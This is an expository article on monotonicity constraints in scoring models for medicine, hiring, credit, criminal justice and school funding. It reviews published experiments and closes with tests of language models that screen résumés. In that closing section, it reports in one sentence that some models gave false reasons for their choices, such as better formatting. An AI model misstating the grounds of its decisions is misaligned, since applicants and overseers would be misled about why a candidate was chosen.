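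Someone also has to notice the problem. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and would investigate before editing the model. The earlier team missed the chest pain pattern because, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system never learned a rule about it. A constraint on asthma alone would have left the other two patterns in place, while constraints on every illness from the start would have hidden the evidence that treatment was distorting the data. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists this kind of masking among the method's limitations in a guide called *Monotonicity Constraints*. A developer can avoid most of the problem by training an unconstrained model first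 and looking at its curves.

The same model's predicted risk drops for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues put this down to mild overfitting, as the data contain very few patients over 95. *Interpretability, Then What?* reports that physicians would not accept the drop without robust evidence, because acting on it could deprive very old people of care. A constraint on age suits this case well because it prevents a potentially harmful drop unless there is enough evidence to justify lifting the constraint.

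### Attributes with a best middle range

For many medical measurements, both high and low values are dangerous, so a constraint in either direction is wrong. In the pneumonia model, risk is low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher from 32°C to 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. If the developer required risk never to fall as temperature rises, a patient at 33°C could not get a higher risk score than an otherwise identical one at 38°C. Low diastolic blood pressure, between 20 and 50, can more than double the odds of death, but a rule that risk may never fall as blood pressure rises would prevent the model from reflecting this.

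The developer can often get around this by splitting the attribute in two. With T as the temperature, the new inputs could be

below = max(0, 36 − T) and above = max(0, T − 40),

each with a constraint that more of it may only raise the predicted risk. This works only if someone knows where the safe range lies and how the hospital records the measurement. In the same data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, because staff entered 0 when the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Going from 0 to 20 in that column means going from a healthy heart to one that has nearly stopped.

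Sometimes predicted risk rises and then falls because the data combine different groups of patients. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days of leaving. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis, which brought them in once or twice a week and kept them under regular care. A model with a monotonicity constraint would either rate the dialysis patients as the most likely to return or leave out the increase in risk from the first few visits.

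A middle amount of work experience may be best too. The Turing Institute's guide gives experience and job performance as an example of an inverted U, where performance rises at first and later declines. Wang and Gupta's résumé example has the same shape, but they attribute the decline to recruiters' bias against older candidates. An employer can't tell from ratings alone which explanation is right, because both produce the same curve. It would need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the raters. If it imposes the constraint without one, it is assuming that Wang and Gupta's explanation is right.

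### Overqualified applicants

Employers who turn away overqualified applicants usually say they will get bored and leave. *70% of Employers Say They’ll Hire Overqualified Candidates* (Express Employment Professionals, 2025) reports a June 2025 Harris Poll survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, carried out for Express, a staffing company. In the survey, 70% said their company typically considers overqualified candidates. But 75% believed these hires struggle to stay motivated in lower-level jobs, and 74% believed they leave as soon as something better comes along. Asked to choose, 58% would rather train someone new than risk an overqualified employee losing interest.

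If overqualified people do leave sooner, the reversal is like the one with the strict college. The employer wants to know how long a candidate will stay, has no direct information about it, and uses qualifications as a proxy. It could instead ask candidates about their plans, or offer a contract that rewards staying. Employers' guesses also seem to depend on more than qualifications. *Too Good to Hire?* (Galperin, Hahl and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which managers penalized highly capable candidates because they doubted their commitment. *Being overqualified for a job impacts women and men differently* (World Economic Forum, 2022) describes managers who had such doubts about overqualified men but saw overqualified women as keen to stay.

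Cole and Williamson's main example of score resentment is rejection for being overqualified, but nobody seems to have surveyed people directly on whether such a rejection is fair. A Harris Poll survey of job seekers, reported in Express Employment Professionals' *Applying When You're Overqualified*, comes close. In it, 81% of 1,000 American job seekers and 83% of 503 Canadian ones said that organizations miss out by rejecting overqualified candidates too quickly. But people can believe that employers lose out without thinking that the rejected candidates have a complaint. The survey also found that 55% of the American job seekers thought it impossible to compete against an overqualified candidate, so many job seekers would benefit from the practice that Cole and Williamson expect people to resent.

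### When people disagree about the direction

A doctor can say which temperatures are dangerous, but the right direction for income depends on what the score is for. A lender favors applicants with higher incomes because they are more likely to repay, while a scholarship fund favors those with lower incomes because they need the money more. A subsidized student loan program has both aims, and a constraint in either direction would settle the conflict the same way for every applicant. Such a program might do better with two scores, one for ability to repay, which must reach a minimum, and one for need, which ranks those who qualify.

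*A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) separates the two questions in a similar way. It proposes asking people which of two loan applicants is more deserving, and they might choose the one with fewer past defaults. It also proposes asking which applicant would benefit more from the loan, and they might choose a student.

The right constraint for an attribute depends on the decision the score is used for, so even a single paper can treat the same attribute in two ways. When Cole and Williamson define their method, they name years in the current position as an attribute on which they don't want to impose a value judgment. In their German credit experiment, however, they require that a longer time in a job never lower the score. Both choices make sense, since steady employment matters to a lender in a way that it may not to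 an employer.

The meaning of a monotonicity constraint can depend on the other inputs. For German credit, Cole and Williamson also require that asking for more months to repay never raise the score, with the loan amount and the payment's share of income held fixed. Ignoring interest, someone who borrows €6,000 over 12 months pays €500 a month. If that is 10% of their income, they earn €5,000 a month. Someone who borrows the same amount over 24 months at the same share of income pays €250 a month and earns €2,500. Unless income is itself an input, the constraint compares a richer borrower with a poorer one, although it is meant to compare borrowers by their patience.

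In criminal justice, predicting reoffending can conflict with assigning blame. Chen and Ye apply their strong pairwise condition to the COMPAS data, which means that replacing a misdemeanor with a felony may never lower the predicted risk of reoffending. One of their models violates this condition because it gives a lower risk to someone with two felonies than to someone with one felony and one misdemeanor. Chen and Ye call this a serious violation of fairness, since they think the person with two felonies should receive the harsher punishment. They conclude that nobody should use an algorithm that violates the condition, and add that fairness matters more than accuracy here.

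That argument works if the score sets a punishment. It may not work if a judge uses the score to estimate who will reoffend, because the person with the more serious record isn't necessarily the more dangerous one. Chen and Ye could reply that a court shouldn't reward a worse record whatever the statistics show, which is a strong reply when someone's liberty is at stake. But a court that accepts this reply should stop describing the score as a pure prediction.

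### Favoring a group without causing resentment

Wang and Gupta's principle "favor the less fortunate" conflicts with Cole and Williamson's ban on class resentment. A score can satisfy both only if it ignores group membership, in which case it gives no group an advantage.

The conflict depends on how the developer classifies the attribute. Suppose a college treats poverty as an ordinary attribute instead of a protected one and declares that more poverty is "better", meaning that it gives an applicant a stronger claim to a place. A richer applicant who loses out to a poorer one with the same grades then by definition feels neither class resentment nor score resentment, though they may be just as angry as before. The definitions reflect a decision about whether poverty should count, and can't be used to justify that decision.

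Cole and Williamson's case against different treatment is partly practical, since people who face a stricter cutoff than another group often object and sometimes sue. Wang and Gupta can answer that a donor or a college may accept some anger to help people who have less. That answer is more convincing for gifts, such as the school projects in their experiment, than for college places that applicants believe they have earned.

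People's beliefs about what they have earned also depend on what they know. Richter (2024) describes research in which both liberals and conservatives changed their views about the fairness of hiring and promotion after learning of candidates' earlier advantages or disadvantages. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, suspects that people rarely think about unequal starting points when they judge whether a merit-based process is fair. So a constraint that seems obviously fair when people see only an applicant's GPA and test score may seem less fair once they know how the applicant got them.

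### Who sets the direction

Cole and Williamson chose the constraint directions for German credit by intuition. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a bank's applicants could fairly ask why a programmer's intuition should bind them. The Turing Institute's guide says that choosing directions takes substantial expertise in the field. Experts are the right people to judge an empirical claim, such as whether people with more savings are more likely to repay, but their expertise gives them no special authority over whether a poor applicant should get extra points.

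Cole and Williamson suggest polling "fair experts" about which individuals should receive higher outcomes, and training the model to agree with them. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) describes a related poll on individual fairness, in which people compared pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and an algorithm constrained a model to follow their preferences. The paper warns against drawing policy conclusions, because the algorithm did not affect any of the participants, and suggests asking prison inmates instead.

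*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) also uses COMPAS data. Ten people judged 500 pairs of defendants from each of two racial groups, deciding whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in each pair similarly. Their answers can support a rule that limits the gap between two scores, but not a monotonicity constraint, which would require them to answer the harder question of which defendant should score higher.

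Judges' comparisons of whole applicants might be inconsistent when combined by majority vote. Suppose three judges rank applicants A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, A should beat B, B should beat C and C should beat A. No score can reproduce that cycle, and a score can avoid ranking an applicant below someone they beat only by giving all three the same number. Constraints on single attributes avoid such cycles because the judges vote once on each attribute, such as whether more savings is better, and never compare whole applicants. However, these constraints leave most pairs of applicants undecided.

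When the direction of a constraint depends on a moral judgment, a public body with a mandate, such as a legislature or the board of a state university, has a better claim to choose it than a developer does. Whoever decides, it would help to publish each direction with its reason and say whether the reason is empirical or moral. Applicants could then use data to challenge an empirical claim, such as one about savings, and arguments to challenge a moral claim, such as one about poverty.

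### Misuses

A monotonicity constraint can protect an advantage bought with money. Suppose paid tutoring raises a student's test score by 50 points but makes no difference to how well the student does at college. Of two applicants who score 1300, the tutored one would have scored 1250 without help. A model given both the test score and the hours of tutoring will learn to rate the tutored applicant lower, which is a fair correction. If the developer decides that preparation is good and requires that more tutoring never lower an applicant's rating, the constraint prevents this correction.

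There seems to be no documented case of a college or employer constraining paid activities in this way. Wang and Gupta constrain poverty but not hours of extracurricular activities in their illustration of group differences. The Turing Institute's guide does recommend that a mortgage model always count higher income and longer employment in the applicant's favor. That protects people who are already better off, but both attributes bear directly on repayment, and the guide recommends the constraint for transparency, not as a remedy for inequality. Defenders of monotonicity can fairly say that tutoring is a case of choosing the wrong direction, which no method can prevent.

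Commercial software makes it easy to misuse monotonicity constraints by setting their directions automatically. H2O's Driverless AI sets directions by correlation and, by default, leaves attributes with a correlation weaker than 0.1 unconstrained, according to H2O's documentation page *Monotonicity Constraints*. The page's example settings for a fully monotone model lower this threshold to 0.01.

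In the example with the strict college, the correlation between GPA and passing the bar is about −0.09. The default cutoff would leave GPA unconstrained, but with a cutoff of 0.01, the program would require that a higher GPA never raise the score. Adding the college as an input would no longer fix the model, because the program constrains each attribute based on that attribute's own correlation with the outcome. For applicants from ordinary colleges, the closest permitted fit would predict a 67% pass rate at both GPAs, although the true rates are 60% at the lower GPA and 70% at the higher. The same procedure could turn the asthma pattern into a requirement that asthma never raise a patient's predicted risk.

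The software lets users set directions by hand, and nobody appears to have documented a case in which an automatic direction harmed an applicant or patient. But a constraint that copies its direction from the data can't overrule the data when they are wrong, which is its purpose in the ethical argument.

A third misuse would be to present a monotone score as proof that a system is fair. There seems to be no documented case of a company doing so. Chen and Ye come closest to using monotonicity as a substitute for fairness, but they treat a violation as a reason to reject a model and don't claim that a model without violations is fair. Cole and Williamson's term "monotonically fair" could mislead someone who sees only the label, though they combine the constraint with a penalty for gaps between groups. Wang and Gupta accept that monotonicity constraints aren't sufficient for responsible AI,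 but they go too far in calling them "necessary". If a constraint requires risk to rise with temperature, a model that correctly gives a higher risk to patients with very low temperatures is better because it violates the constraint.

A monotonicity constraint doesn't determine which of two applicants ranks higher when one has the better test score and the other is ahead on something else. Someone might still argue that because a better score may never hurt an applicant, the one with the higher test score must always win. Lawsuits over admissions often compare applicants by their test scores, but there seems to be no record of anyone citing a monotonicity constraint in support.

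Some philosophers deny that better qualifications give an applicant a stronger claim to a job, even when the applicants differ only in their qualifications. *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?* argues that being the best qualified gives a candidate no claim to a job. Carey, in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that justice often requires employers to draw lots among all sufficiently qualified candidates, because each has an equal moral claim to meaningful work. Carey's lottery still satisfies a monotonicity constraint on qualifications, although the best candidate can lose the draw.

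## Experiments on law school, credit and school funding data

Monotonicity constraints can lower accuracy and may narrow gaps between groups. Both effects depend on the data, so researchers have to measure them. In 2020, Wang and Gupta ran some of the first experiments, on data about law students, credit card users and requests for school funding. They split each dataset once at random, using 70% for training, 10% for choosing the learning rate and 20% for testing. On each dataset, they trained an additive model, which has a separate curve for each attribute, with and without constraints.

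### Law school

The law school models predicted who would pass the bar exam from two inputs, GPA and LSAT score.

| Model | Constrained inputs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Additive | GPA and LSAT score | 94.90% | 94.97% |
| Neural network | None | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Gradient boosted trees | None | 95.04% | 94.80% |

The constrained model did worst on the training data and best on the test data, as one would expect if the constraint stopped it from fitting noise. But the test set has only about 5,450 students, so the best model classified just nine more of them correctly than the worst. In the full dataset, 94.86% of students passed. On a test set with the same pass rate, predicting that everyone passes would classify more students correctly than the boosted trees did, and only about six fewer than the constrained model.

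Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a school that ranks its applicants. Suppose one model's predicted chance of passing climbs from 90% to 99% as GPA rises, while another's falls from 99% to 90%. Both models predict that everyone will pass, so they are equally accurate, but they rank applicants in opposite orders. The experiment shows that ordinary models can penalize good grades with no visible effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty leaves predictions just as good, because a constraint in the wrong direction might also have had no visible effect on accuracy.

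A later test by Chen and Zhang used AUC, which does depend on the ranking. They predicted which of 18,692 students would pass the bar on the first attempt, as 90% did. Their models had nine inputs, including law school grades. A standard neural network, an additive network and a monotone additive network of the kind that Chen and Ye designed all had an AUC of 0.889, so on these data the constraints did not noticeably worsen even the ranking. Applicants to law school don't have law school grades yet, so the result is more relevant to awarding scholarships to current students, the use Chen and Zhang suggest, than to admissions.

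Chen and Zhang's unconstrained additive network slightly penalized high grades in the first year of law school. They call this unfair to students who worked hard that year, and worry that it would discourage others from doing the same. But the network also had each student's cumulative law school GPA as an input. Of two students with the same cumulative GPA, the one with the higher first-year GPA generally did worse in later years. The penalty may therefore reflect a real disadvantage of falling grades, and the equal AUCs don't show whether it does.

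### Late payments in Taiwan

Credit data provide a better test of accuracy because defaults are more common than failures on the bar exam. Wang and Gupta used 2005 records from 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. Only 122 of the roughly 21,000 training examples involved a payment three or more months overdue, so the average default rates for long delays were noisy. The unconstrained model followed those averages and rated people five or six months behind as less risky than people two or three months behind, which the constraint prevented.

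With marital status and one month's repayment record as the only inputs, test accuracy was 81.60% with the constraint and 81.55% without it. With all 24 inputs, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86% when six months of repayment records were constrained. Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to the randomness of the sample, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed.

Chance is a doubtful explanation for the drop, which amounts to about 70 fewer correct predictions among the 6,000 people in the test set. If both models were tested on the same people, they would have to disagree about more than a fifth of them for chance to be plausible. The drop also looks larger when compared with a simple baseline. Predicting that nobody defaults would be right about 78% of the time, so the constraint removed more than a quarter of the model's improvement over that baseline.

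### The cost across five credit datasets

The best current evidence on how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance comes from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a December 2025 benchmark by the economist Petr Koklev. It includes the Taiwanese data and four other public datasets. On each dataset, Koklev used three software libraries to train boosted trees with and without constraints. Both versions used the same training and test cases, and Koklev tuned them over the same grid of up to 625 settings. To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev resampled the test cases 1,000 times and compared the two versions on each resample.

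The benchmark reports performance losses as relative changes, so a fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1%. It also uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a model predicts a 30% risk, the squared difference is 0.49 for a borrower who defaults and 0.09 for one who repays.

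The ranges below cover the three libraries, and negative numbers mean the constrained model did better. The last column gives the loss when Koklev reversed every constraint, which he did only in XGBoost.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score | Loss of AUC with reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% | 9.7% |
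| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% | About 3.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% | 2.5% |

On the Taiwanese data, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of AUC excludes zero for all three libraries. The loss is small, but it suggests that Wang and Gupta were too quick to attribute their own loss to chance. The German results are much less certain because the test set has only 300 people. With XGBoost, for instance, the interval runs from a 1.0% gain to a 3.2% loss.

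Relative changes in AUC can understate a loss, because a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. If a model's AUC is 0.80, a 2.9% loss lowers it to about 0.777, which removes 8% of the model's advantage over chance.

How much the constraints reduce performance also depends on the measure. Only 4.7% of the Polish companies went bankrupt, and a bank would want to know whether the companies at the top of its risk list are the ones that fail. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on this, fell by 14% to 16%, while AUC fell much less.

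Koklev suggests that the Polish models had too many constraints for the number of companies. That may be right, but five datasets aren't enough to separate the effect of many constraints from the effect of little data. The German dataset is even smaller, but its four constraints didn't clearly hurt performance.

Another possibility is that some of the 41 directions were wrong. Financial ratios can be misleading when a company is in trouble. A company that loses €1 million and has equity of −€10 million has a return on equity of +10%, the same as a healthy company that earns €1 million on equity of €10 million. If a developer required that a higher return never raise the predicted risk, the failing company would benefit from its misleading return.

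### What happens when the directions are wrong

Koklev's constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.9% in their intended direction and 8.6% when reversed, so the choice of direction matters. A reversed constraint might require that a higher income never lower the predicted risk of default.

If actual risk falls as income rises, a model that is not allowed to predict lower risk for higher incomes can usually do no better than ignore income. Reversing the constraints is therefore roughly like deleting the constrained inputs. This helps explain why the loss was largest for Give Me Some Credit, where six of the ten inputs had constraints and many of them described payment history or debt.

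On the Polish data, the reversed constraints reduced predictive performance only about 1.6 times as much as the intended ones. Koklev concludes that constraining a model on these data noticeably reduces performance in either direction. But he also advises developers to reconsider any constraints that reduce performance about as much as reversed ones do, and by that standard the directions chosen for the Polish data are worth reconsidering.

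A small loss in performance doesn't prove that a constraint's direction is right, either. On the German data, the losses from reversing all four constraints were not statistically distinguishable from zero. One wrong direction among many correct ones could be even harder to notice, but the benchmark didn't test this.

The test also cannot show whether a constraint is justified when a developer adopts it on moral grounds or to correct biased labels. If bias against older candidates dominated recruiters' ratings, for example, a rule that more experience must never lower a score would fit those ratings poorly, while the opposite rule would fit them well.

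### Violations in criminology, health and finance

Chen and Zhang also tested the monotone additive network outside education, on the COMPAS data on reoffending, records of lung cancer patients who had surgery, and home equity loan applications from the credit scoring company FICO. Some constraints were pairwise, meaning that one attribute must count for at least as much as another.

| AUC on test data | Standard neural network | Additive network | Monotone additive network |
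|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Lung surgery | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| FICO home equity loans | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

The monotone network was never worse, but each result comes from a single split of the data, without a measure of uncertainty. The networks also had only two hidden units each, so the results are weak evidence of how much the constraints would reduce a larger model's performance.

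The monotone network's higher AUC on the surgery data is especially weak evidence that the constraint helped. Of the 117 patients in the test set, 16 died within a year. The two additive networks each missed all 16 deaths and wrongly predicted that eight survivors would die, for a total of 24 errors each. Predicting that everyone would survive would have produced only 16 errors.

These experiments are more useful as examples of what an unconstrained model can learn. In the COMPAS data, the additive network gave juvenile misdemeanors much more weight than juvenile felonies. In the surgery data, it treated a cough as a worse sign than coughing up blood or difficulty breathing. In the FICO loan data, its predicted risk didn't always rise with the seriousness of a recent missed payment, and it sometimes gave older missed payments more weight than recent ones.

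Noise can easily produce pairwise violations like these. Chen and Zhang simulated two attributes that both raised the outcome, the first always by more than the second at the same level. They checked whether averages from 10,000 simulated cases showed the same pattern. The averages dipped in 5.4% of runs for the first attribute and 21.6% for the second, but they broke the pairwise rule in 69.2% of runs. The true effects had similar weights, 1.2 and 1, so a larger difference would presumably have produced fewer violations.

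None of these experiments measured how many real people a violation would affect. Chen and Zhang, like Wang and Gupta, mostly show curves, and a curve can have a large dip in a range that contains almost no people. Cole and Williamson came closer by counting the people in their test data who did worse than someone with a worse record.

### Who wins and who loses

A constraint can change individual people's scores while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans with and without monotonicity constraints, then compared the resulting default probabilities for each borrower.

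The constraints pulled predictions toward the average, so high-risk borrowers tended to look safer and low-risk borrowers riskier. Predicted risk also fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which helps explain why the constrained model was slightly less accurate. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, write in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience, that the low-risk borrowers who now looked riskier were often younger people with higher incomes.

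Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. But the effect on an individual borrower depends on the lender's cutoff. Suppose the average risk is 20% and every prediction moves a tenth of the way toward it. One borrower's predicted risk rises from 9% to 10.1%, and another's falls from 31% to 29.9%. A lender that rejects anyone above 10% would now turn away the first borrower, and a lender with a 30% cutoff would now accept the second. If a lender instead makes a fixed number of loans to the lowest-risk applicants, the same people get loans in this example, because their order doesn't change.

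de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso are more cautious than the study's conclusion, and warn that the shift could affect some demographic groups more than others. Whether the younger, richer borrowers have a complaint depends partly on how often they actually defaulted. If the unconstrained model had underestimated their risk, the constraint corrected an error in their favor. If it had been right about them, they would pay for a rule that is supposed to prevent unfair treatment.

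### Gaps between groups

Few of these studies measured differences between groups. Wang and Gupta did so only in their third experiment, which used 619,327 projects from DonorsChoose.org, a website where American schoolteachers ask donors to pay for classroom materials. The models predicted which projects the site would classify as "exciting", a label that only 5.91% of projects received and that depends partly on whether the project was fully funded.

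The constraints prevented a project's score from falling if its school was poorer or if it reached more students, all else equal. Without them, a model with only these two inputs ranked projects at schools in the second-highest of four poverty levels below projects at schools in the second-lowest, even when the projects reached similar numbers of students.

For each pair of poverty levels, Wang and Gupta subtracted the poorer schools' selection rate from the richer schools' rate. The largest positive difference is the parity gap in the table below. The equal opportunity gap is calculated the same way, but only for "exciting" projects.

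| Inputs | Constraints | Test AUC | Largest parity gap | Largest equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.517 | 0.70 points | 0.71 points |
| 2 | Poverty and students reached | 0.518 | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |
| 28 | None | 0.746 | 0.75 points | 0.40 points |
| 28 | Poverty and students reached | 0.746 | 0.26 points | 0.33 points |

The gaps are in percentage points. In the two-input model they almost disappear, but that model was barely better than chance at finding exciting projects, so it had little accuracy to lose. In the 28-input model, which is a more serious test, the parity gap fell by about two-thirds and the AUC didn't change.

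That is the best evidence so far that a monotonicity constraint can narrow a gap between groups with no visible drawback. But it is hard to tell how much the improvement matters, because Wang and Gupta don't report what share of projects their model selected. A gap of 0.75 points is minor if the model selects half of all projects, but substantial if it selects 2%. They also added both constraints at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the poverty constraint.

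The change in equal opportunity, a reduction of 0.07 points, is too small to support any conclusion. If the test set had the usual proportion of exciting projects, spread evenly across the four poverty levels, each level would have about 1,830 of them, and the reduction would correspond to about one project. Even in the full dataset, it would correspond to about six.

*Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the few other comparisons, using simulated credit applications and boosted trees with a single split each. It measures fairness with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Adding monotonicity constraints made the ratio worse on the training data and better on the test data. This result gives no reason to expect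 a consistent effect in either direction, and a simulation can't show what would happen at a real lender.

Cole and Williamson measured gaps by sex, race and age on real data, but they also trained their models to narrow those gaps. Their results therefore show how monotonicity combines with another fairness goal, not how monotonicity alone affects group gaps.

Chen and Zhang left race and sex out of their models and didn't measure gaps between groups. Koklev found that constraints often barely reduce predictive performance, but all four of his measures concern that performance, so a lender can't tell from his results whether constraints help or hurt any group.

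*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 92.1% of white students and 72.3% of non-white students in the law school data passed the bar. Wang and Gupta reported only accuracy for this experiment, though they could also have compared how their models ranked the two groups.

### Who is missing from the data

According to *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998), the Law School Admission Council began the study that produced the law school data mainly in response to rumors that very few examinees of color passed the bar. The rumors were making potential applicants doubt that law school was worth the cost. The study followed people who had already started law school in 1991, though researchers often use the data as if they described admissions. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) puts the number of participants at 27,478 and notes that the data include up to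 five attempts at the bar exam.

The definition of success also varies between experiments. Wang and Gupta's pass rate of 94.86% probably counts everyone who eventually passed, since only 90% of Chen and Zhang's students passed on the first try. A student who passed on the fifth attempt may therefore count as a success in Wang and Gupta's experiment but as a failure in Chen and Zhang's.

Some law school datasets include rejected applicants. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) uses 19,789 records from 2013 to 2019 that applicants reported on a public website. But the label is whether a school admitted the applicant, not whether the applicant later passed the bar, so a model trained on it learns to imitate past admissions decisions, including any unfair ones. Like datasets limited to admitted students, this one doesn't show how rejected applicants would have done at law school.

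The credit data also cover only people who received credit. The Lending Club records cover loans that borrowers either repaid or defaulted on, and the Taiwanese records cover people who already had a credit card. These experiments therefore can't show how accurate the constrained scores would be for people whom lenders rejected.

For school funding, the label may be unfair. Whether a project gets full funding depends on donors, who may prefer certain schools or kinds of requests for reasons unrelated to need. Wang and Gupta suggest that a model trained on these data could decide which projects to show potential donors, but a higher position on the page doesn't guarantee a donation. To find out whether the constraint helps poorer schools, the website could show the constrained ranking to some visitors and the unconstrained one to others, then compare how much money those schools receive under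 each ranking.

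## Tests of language models that screen applicants

A developer can make an ordinary network monotone in GPA by restricting the weights between GPA and the score. A language model that reads résumés has no separate input for grades or experience. It receives the text as a sequence of word fragments and processes a degree, a name and a hobby with the same weights, so a developer can't restrict the weights for GPA alone.

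"All else equal" is also harder to define for text. Adding a line about SQL, a language for querying databases, makes a résumé longer, moves other lines down and may change how the model processes the rest.

Researchers test a language model for monotonicity by adding or removing a qualification and checking that the model's judgment changes in the right direction. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score for any résumé, only which of two résumés should score higher. As with conventional models, a single failure proves that the model isn't monotonic, while a pass shows only that the test found no violation in the résumés it compared.

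### Pairs with a known order

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology. For each job, two language models wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They also wrote better versions with one to three preferred qualifications added, and worse versions with one to three required ones removed. The better candidate in each pair has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so the comparison doesn't require weighing one skill against another. Nine models compared the pairs and could choose either candidate or neither.

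| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Share of errors where it chose the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 6% |
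| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |

The ranges show results for résumés written by each of the two models. Over all pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more than 90% of the time.

Most of the errors don't violate an ordinary monotonicity constraint. Choosing neither candidate is a tie, which the constraint allows, and only choosing the worse one violates it. The test is closer to the strict version of the constraint, under which an extra qualification has to raise the score. Multiplying each model's error rate by the last column suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the worse candidate in roughly 0.3% of pairs. The figure is about 2% or less for eight of the nine models and about 18% for the other, Llama 3.1 8B.

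Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs with identical qualifications but different wording and different signals of race or sex, where the right answer is "neither". For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer 99% of the time, GPT-5 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 95%. Llama 3.3 70B gave it 96% of the time, largely because it chose neither so often in general. Gemma 3 12B was fairly good at spotting the better candidate but chose neither in only 37% of the equal pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18%. Some models gave false reasons for their choice, such as better formatting.

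These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. When the researchers edited real résumés from Reddit in the same way, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Rephrasing the instructions by hand barely affected Claude Sonnet 4's share but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 96% to 69%.

A few of the errors are debatable. Seven of eight models chose neither candidate when one had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. The job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a tie was defensible if both had the experience.

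All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. Larger and newer models generally did better in this test, so models released since then may make fewer errors.

### How the question affects the answer

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote 15 versions of one résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and hospital operations manager, for a total of 210. For each job, the base version met every requirement, seven versions lacked one to three required qualifications, and seven added one to three preferred ones.

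They asked for judgments in six forms: a decision to shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. For the first three, the table shows the share of jobs in which the average judgment over 20 runs moved in the expected direction. Each range spans the results for the four models.

| Form of judgment | One required qualification removed | Three removed | One preferred qualification added | Three added |
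|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | 0–71% | 14–86% | 0–29% | 0–29% |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | 43–93% | 71–100% | 14–57% | 14–71% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 79–100% | 93–100% | 57–93% | 64–100% |

Changes to the résumé affected scores most often and yes-or-no decisions least often. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that always shortlists the base résumé can't shortlist an improved version more often. For the backend job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones, yet the model shortlisted every version every time. Its decisions satisfied monotonicity but didn't distinguish a candidate who met the requirements from one who didn't.

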